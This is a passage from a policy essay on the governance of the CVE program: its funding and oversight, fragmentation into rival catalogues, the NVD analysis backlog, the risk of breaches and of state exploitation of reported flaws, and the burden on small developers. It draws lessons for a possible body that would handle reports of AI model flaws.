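CISA has since replaced the stopgap with a longer contract. According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), CVE used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget and now appears to have a protected place in it. But the amount and conditions of the funding are secret, even from the CVE Board, which is supposed to oversee the program. MITRE refused a Board member's repeated requests to see the contract, and a separate freedom-of-information request for it went unanswered. The 24-member Board is also largely advisory, and MITRE makes the final decisions.

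The usual remedy for this dependence is to have several funders. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of failing to pay in any year. A body with one funder has a 5% chance of losing all its income. With five equal funders, the chance that at least one fails to pay rises to 23%, but the body would usually lose only a fifth of its income, which it could cover from savings. The chance of losing two-fifths or more is about 2%. This assumes that the funders decide independently, which they might not do in a recession.

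Nobody has tried this with CVE, which the US government has always funded alone. During the April crisis, several CVE Board members launched the non-profit CVE Foundation to secure the programme's "long-term viability, stability, and independence", as quoted in Government Technology. A forum post, *CISA vision for the CVE program*, claims that the Foundation had more than enough money committed to run CVE. That claim has not been tested because CISA kept the contract, and the Foundation began to reconsider its plans once CVE's funding looked secure.

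CISA opposes handing CVE to anyone else, arguing that private organisations put shareholders ahead of national security. This objection is fair for a body that depends on software companies for its income, but weaker for a non-profit with many donors. CISA was also defending its own position when it made this argument.

Government sponsorship also has political risks. By March 2026, CISA had had its budget and staff cut and had been without a Senate-confirmed director for more than a year. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CVE, was leaving too.

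A law could make the sponsor more dependable. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that two House Democrats, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, tried to add CVE to the annual defence bill. Their amendment would have given CISA a clear legal role and created a 15-member board to set policy. CISA, NIST and the top-level CVE authorities would have had permanent seats, while industry, academia, researchers and foreign governments would have rotated through the rest. The House Rules Committee did not select the amendment, so it never got a vote.

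Cerkovnik, who was still at CISA in August, welcomed the idea of legal recognition but warned against "overly-restrictive guidance". Her example was a pilot in which selected AI companies will assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities they discover using their own models. CVE may therefore need AI experts among its leaders, and a statute that fixed the membership of its boards could make it harder to add them. She has a point about membership, though CISA also benefits from keeping its discretion. A law for an AI body could guarantee its purpose, its funding and the publication of its contracts, and let the body change the rest.

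The same pilot shows how large developers could gain influence over such a body without anyone intending it. They have the expertise and find many of the flaws, so it makes sense to give them some of the work. If they also funded the body and filled its committees, it might hesitate to reject their requests for more time. Limits on their seats and a fixed levy would help, but CVE offers little evidence on how well such limits work. Even if developers held a third of the body's votes, they would have less control than under self-governance, where each developer already makes every decision about its own product.

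### Rival catalogues

The near-shutdown led other countries and companies to make their own arrangements. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched GCVE, which The Stack describes as a decentralised approach to identifying vulnerabilities. Participating organisations can issue numbers without waiting for a central office to allocate them. ENISA runs a European Vulnerability Database. The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so it could keep assigning them if the programme faltered.

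Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, told Lyons of *The Register* that the scare had reduced confidence in CVE and that the danger now was "split-standards". If Halden's vulnerability had one number in Europe and another in the United States, a hospital might patch it and think a second vulnerability was still open, or mistake two vulnerabilities for one.

This has mostly not happened so far. GCVE's database also lists CVE records, including the one for Amazon's agent software. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA says the European database relies on CVE identifiers and doesn't compete with them. About a fifth of the organisations that can assign CVE numbers are European, and ENISA wants to join CISA and MITRE at the top of the hierarchy. Federation has kept some potential rivals inside the system, which may be its most useful result.

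A central system may not keep all its participants. CSO Online reports early discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE. A source close to the programme said some Europeans don't want to send technical data directly to a system that the US government funds.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a way to limit the damage. Several governments, philanthropies and companies would fund a Global Vulnerability Catalog that would do little more than number and describe vulnerabilities, and each country or region would build its own services on top. Nobody has built the catalog, but the European database already works roughly this way. The same division would suit AI, since governments that disagree about deadlines or penalties could still agree on which flaw they are discussing.

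AI reporting is already fragmented. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems. If Europe, China and the United States each set up a body and refused to share identifiers, someone reporting a flaw or incident would have three places to go instead of 12.

### More reports than anyone can assess

CVE has published more records every year since 2020.

| Year | CVE records published (approximate) |
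|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,300 |
| 2021 | 20,200 |
| 2022 | 25,100 |
| 2023 | 29,000 |
| 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2025 | 48,200 |
| 2026 | More than 67,000 by September 18 |

NIST says that submissions increased by 263% from 2020 to 2025, but this appears to be a mistake. In the table, the 2025 total is 263% of the 2020 total, which is an increase of 163%. Either way, growth has been faster than expected. In February 2026, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, gave a central forecast of about 59,000 records for the year, with a likely range extending to nearly 118,000. CVE passed 59,000 with more than three months left in the year. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, cites a later projection of 96,000 from the website CVEForecast.org.

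Publishing a vulnerability record is easier than analyzing it. NIST's analysts, who add severity scores and product lists to records in the National Vulnerability Database, have had a large backlog since early 2024. They processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. If 96,000 records arrive in 2026, the same output would cover 44% of them. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

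In April 2026, NIST largely gave up on the backlog, moving every waiting entry from before March 1 into a category called "Not Scheduled". According to IT Pro, NIST prioritizes three kinds of vulnerabilities among new entries: those that attackers are known to be exploiting, which it aims to process within one business day; those in software that the federal government uses; and those in software that an executive order defines as critical. Anyone can ask NIST by email to process another entry, but it promises to do so only "as resources allow".

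These choices are defensible for an American agency, but they show how a sponsor's needs can shape a service used worldwide. Under similar rules, an AI body might put a flaw in a federal agency's chatbot ahead of one in a chatbot that millions of families ask about medicines.

CISA has responded to the pressure on CVE with a plan to move the programme from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era". The framework it published in September 2026 covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. It suggests metrics such as how often records need correcting and how quickly the programme resolves conflicts of interest, but Mascellino points out that it sets no targets or deadlines.

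Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts sympathetic but doubtful. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, said he supported everything in CISA's paper, along with "the flag, motherhood and apple pie". But he complained that a large and growing share of new records don't identify the affected product in a form that software can read, so a hospital's scanner, for example, can't match them to the hospital's computers. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said CISA could already measure much of what it proposes but doesn't publish the results. O'Flaherty described a "shake-up" of CVE in November, but the changes were those of the September framework, and there were still few results.

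Federation let CVE grow more than it could have if a central staff had written every record, but its hundreds of separate contributors produce records of uneven quality. A body for AI should probably require a few essential fields from the start and reject records that lack them.

Machine-written reports make the problem worse. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after fewer than one in 20 of the previous year's reports were genuine. Automated triage can help. Suppose a body receives 10,000 reports, 500 of them genuine, and its filter keeps 90% of the genuine reports and rejects 90% of the others. Staff would have only 1,400 reports to read, but the filter would have rejected 50 genuine ones. Finders would therefore need a way to appeal, and staff should regularly check a sample of the rejected reports.

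But AI tools now find many real vulnerabilities, and a filter for false reports helps much less when most reports are true. If 5,000 of the 10,000 were genuine, the same filter would still leave 5,000 to read. The body would then have to decide which real flaws can wait. Discussing CVE, Cerkovnik said that some lower-risk vulnerabilities could wait for a system's next major upgrade, while the most dangerous might need action within days.

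Agencies have begun to automate, but they have published no results that settle how well automation works. The National Vulnerability Database already takes in new records within about an hour (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*), so its delays come from the analysis that follows. NIST collected suggestions for modernising the database from August to October. CISA's new reporting platform, VINCE-NT, has been running only since September. The US government also has Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but expected it to help organisations decide what to patch first.

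Companies that handle their own reports face the same overload, and curl's experience suggests that small projects cope worst. A central body can at least merge duplicate reports, and outsiders can see its backlog. NIST labels the entries it has postponed, whereas Tomas can't tell whether an AI company has postponed his report.

### A store of unfixed flaws

A database of unfixed flaws is an obvious target for attackers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed in 2015 that an intruder had read 185 private reports in its bug tracker, 53 of them about severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla believed the intruder had used at least one to attack Firefox users. The seriousness of this danger can't be judged from CVE, because it reserves a number for an unpublished vulnerability without holding a public description of it.

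That was a company's own store, so leaving reports with developers doesn't remove the risk. Suppose each organisation holding a report has a 1% chance of losing it to an intruder. If only one developer has the flaw, telling a central body raises the chance of a leak from 1% to about 2%. If ten developers share the flaw, they all need the details already, and adding the central body raises the chance only from 9.6% to 10.5%.

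The central body's security therefore matters most for flaws that only the developer needs to know about. The body could leave the technical details of these flaws with the developer and keep only a short description, the deadline and the developer's name. For shared flaws, it could hold the details until every developer had a fix and then move them to a computer with no internet connection. The calculation understates one danger. Intruders would try harder to break into the central body because they would get every developer's flaws at once.

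FLARE-AI has no central store, so it cannot enforce deadlines or detect duplicates. It is too new to show whether this design prevents leaks.

### Governments that exploit what they are told

If the law requires companies to tell a government about unfixed flaws, the government's own hackers could use those flaws without having to steal the information.

The main example is China, where since September 2021 companies that supply software and network equipment have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. Few could have a patch ready by then. The rules also restrict what researchers may publish before a fix exists, and forbid them from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier.

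A few months later, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a logging tool used across much of the internet. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had discovered the vulnerability, and the company had told the tool's maintainers, which is the normal first step in coordinated disclosure.

In *Sleight of Hand*, published in 2023 by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares such reports with organisations connected to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency that runs hacking operations. In 2022, Microsoft wrote that the rule probably helped to explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown vulnerabilities. The evidence shows that these hackers have the opportunity to use the reports,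 and that their behaviour changed as one would expect if they did. It doesn't link a particular company's report to a particular attack, but secret programmes seldom leave public evidence of such links.

Democratic governments also hoard vulnerabilities. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a vulnerability or keep it for intelligence work. In a draft of its directive on disclosure policies for federal agencies, CISA (2019) promised that reports from the public would be used for defensive purposes and would not enter that process. The promise is right, but it covered flaws in the agencies' own systems, and outsiders have no good way to check that the government keeps it. An AI body's founding law should also limit reports to defensive use, and an inspector should be able to see who opened each report.

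The law can also limit what the government learns. The EU's 24-hour rule applies to vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, so at least one hostile group knows about them before the authorities do. China's rule covers flaws that may be known only to the finder and the supplier.

Self-governance offers little protection here, because China's rule applies directly to companies. A developer that sells products in China might have to report a flaw whether or not an international body exists. But a central body could extend the problem to other developers. If it sent ten developers a working attack on all their models and one of them was Chinese, the ministry might have the attack two days later, while the other nine were still fixing the flaw.

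Tiered access is the best answer to the risk of leaks. Microsoft gives selected security firms early details of vulnerabilities so that they can prepare defences. It expelled a Chinese member in 2012 for leaking an attack, which shows that choosing members carefully is not enough. In August 2025, after hackers had exploited vulnerabilities in Microsoft's SharePoint software, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped sending working attack code to members in countries that make them report vulnerabilities to the government. Those members now get a written description instead. This reduces what can leak, but gives honest defenders in those countries less to work from. An AI body could similarly send every developer a description and a test to run on its own model, and release the attack itself only to developers that can keep it secret.

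### Developers too small to comply

If a full incident report takes two people two weeks, a company with four engineers would lose half of them for that time, while a company with 2,000 would barely notice. The small company might avoid looking for incidents or leave the market to larger competitors, which could give those competitors a reason to support strict rules.

CVE spares small vendors much of this work. They don't have to become numbering authorities, because an authority of last resort can assign an identifier for them. This has worked for years, but the authority only assigns the identifier, and the vendor still has to write the patch.

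The Cyber Resilience Act is a closer comparison because its duties are compulsory. Small manufacturers must also send the 24-hour notice, but regulators can't fine them for sending it late. The reporting rules took effect only in September 2026, so it is too soon to know whether small firms comply without the threat of a fine. An AI body could adopt the same exemption and have its staff help with the follow-up report, which is most of the work.

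In return, small developers would get access to warnings. A start-up outside the Frontier Model Forum has no right to the warnings its largest competitors share with each other.
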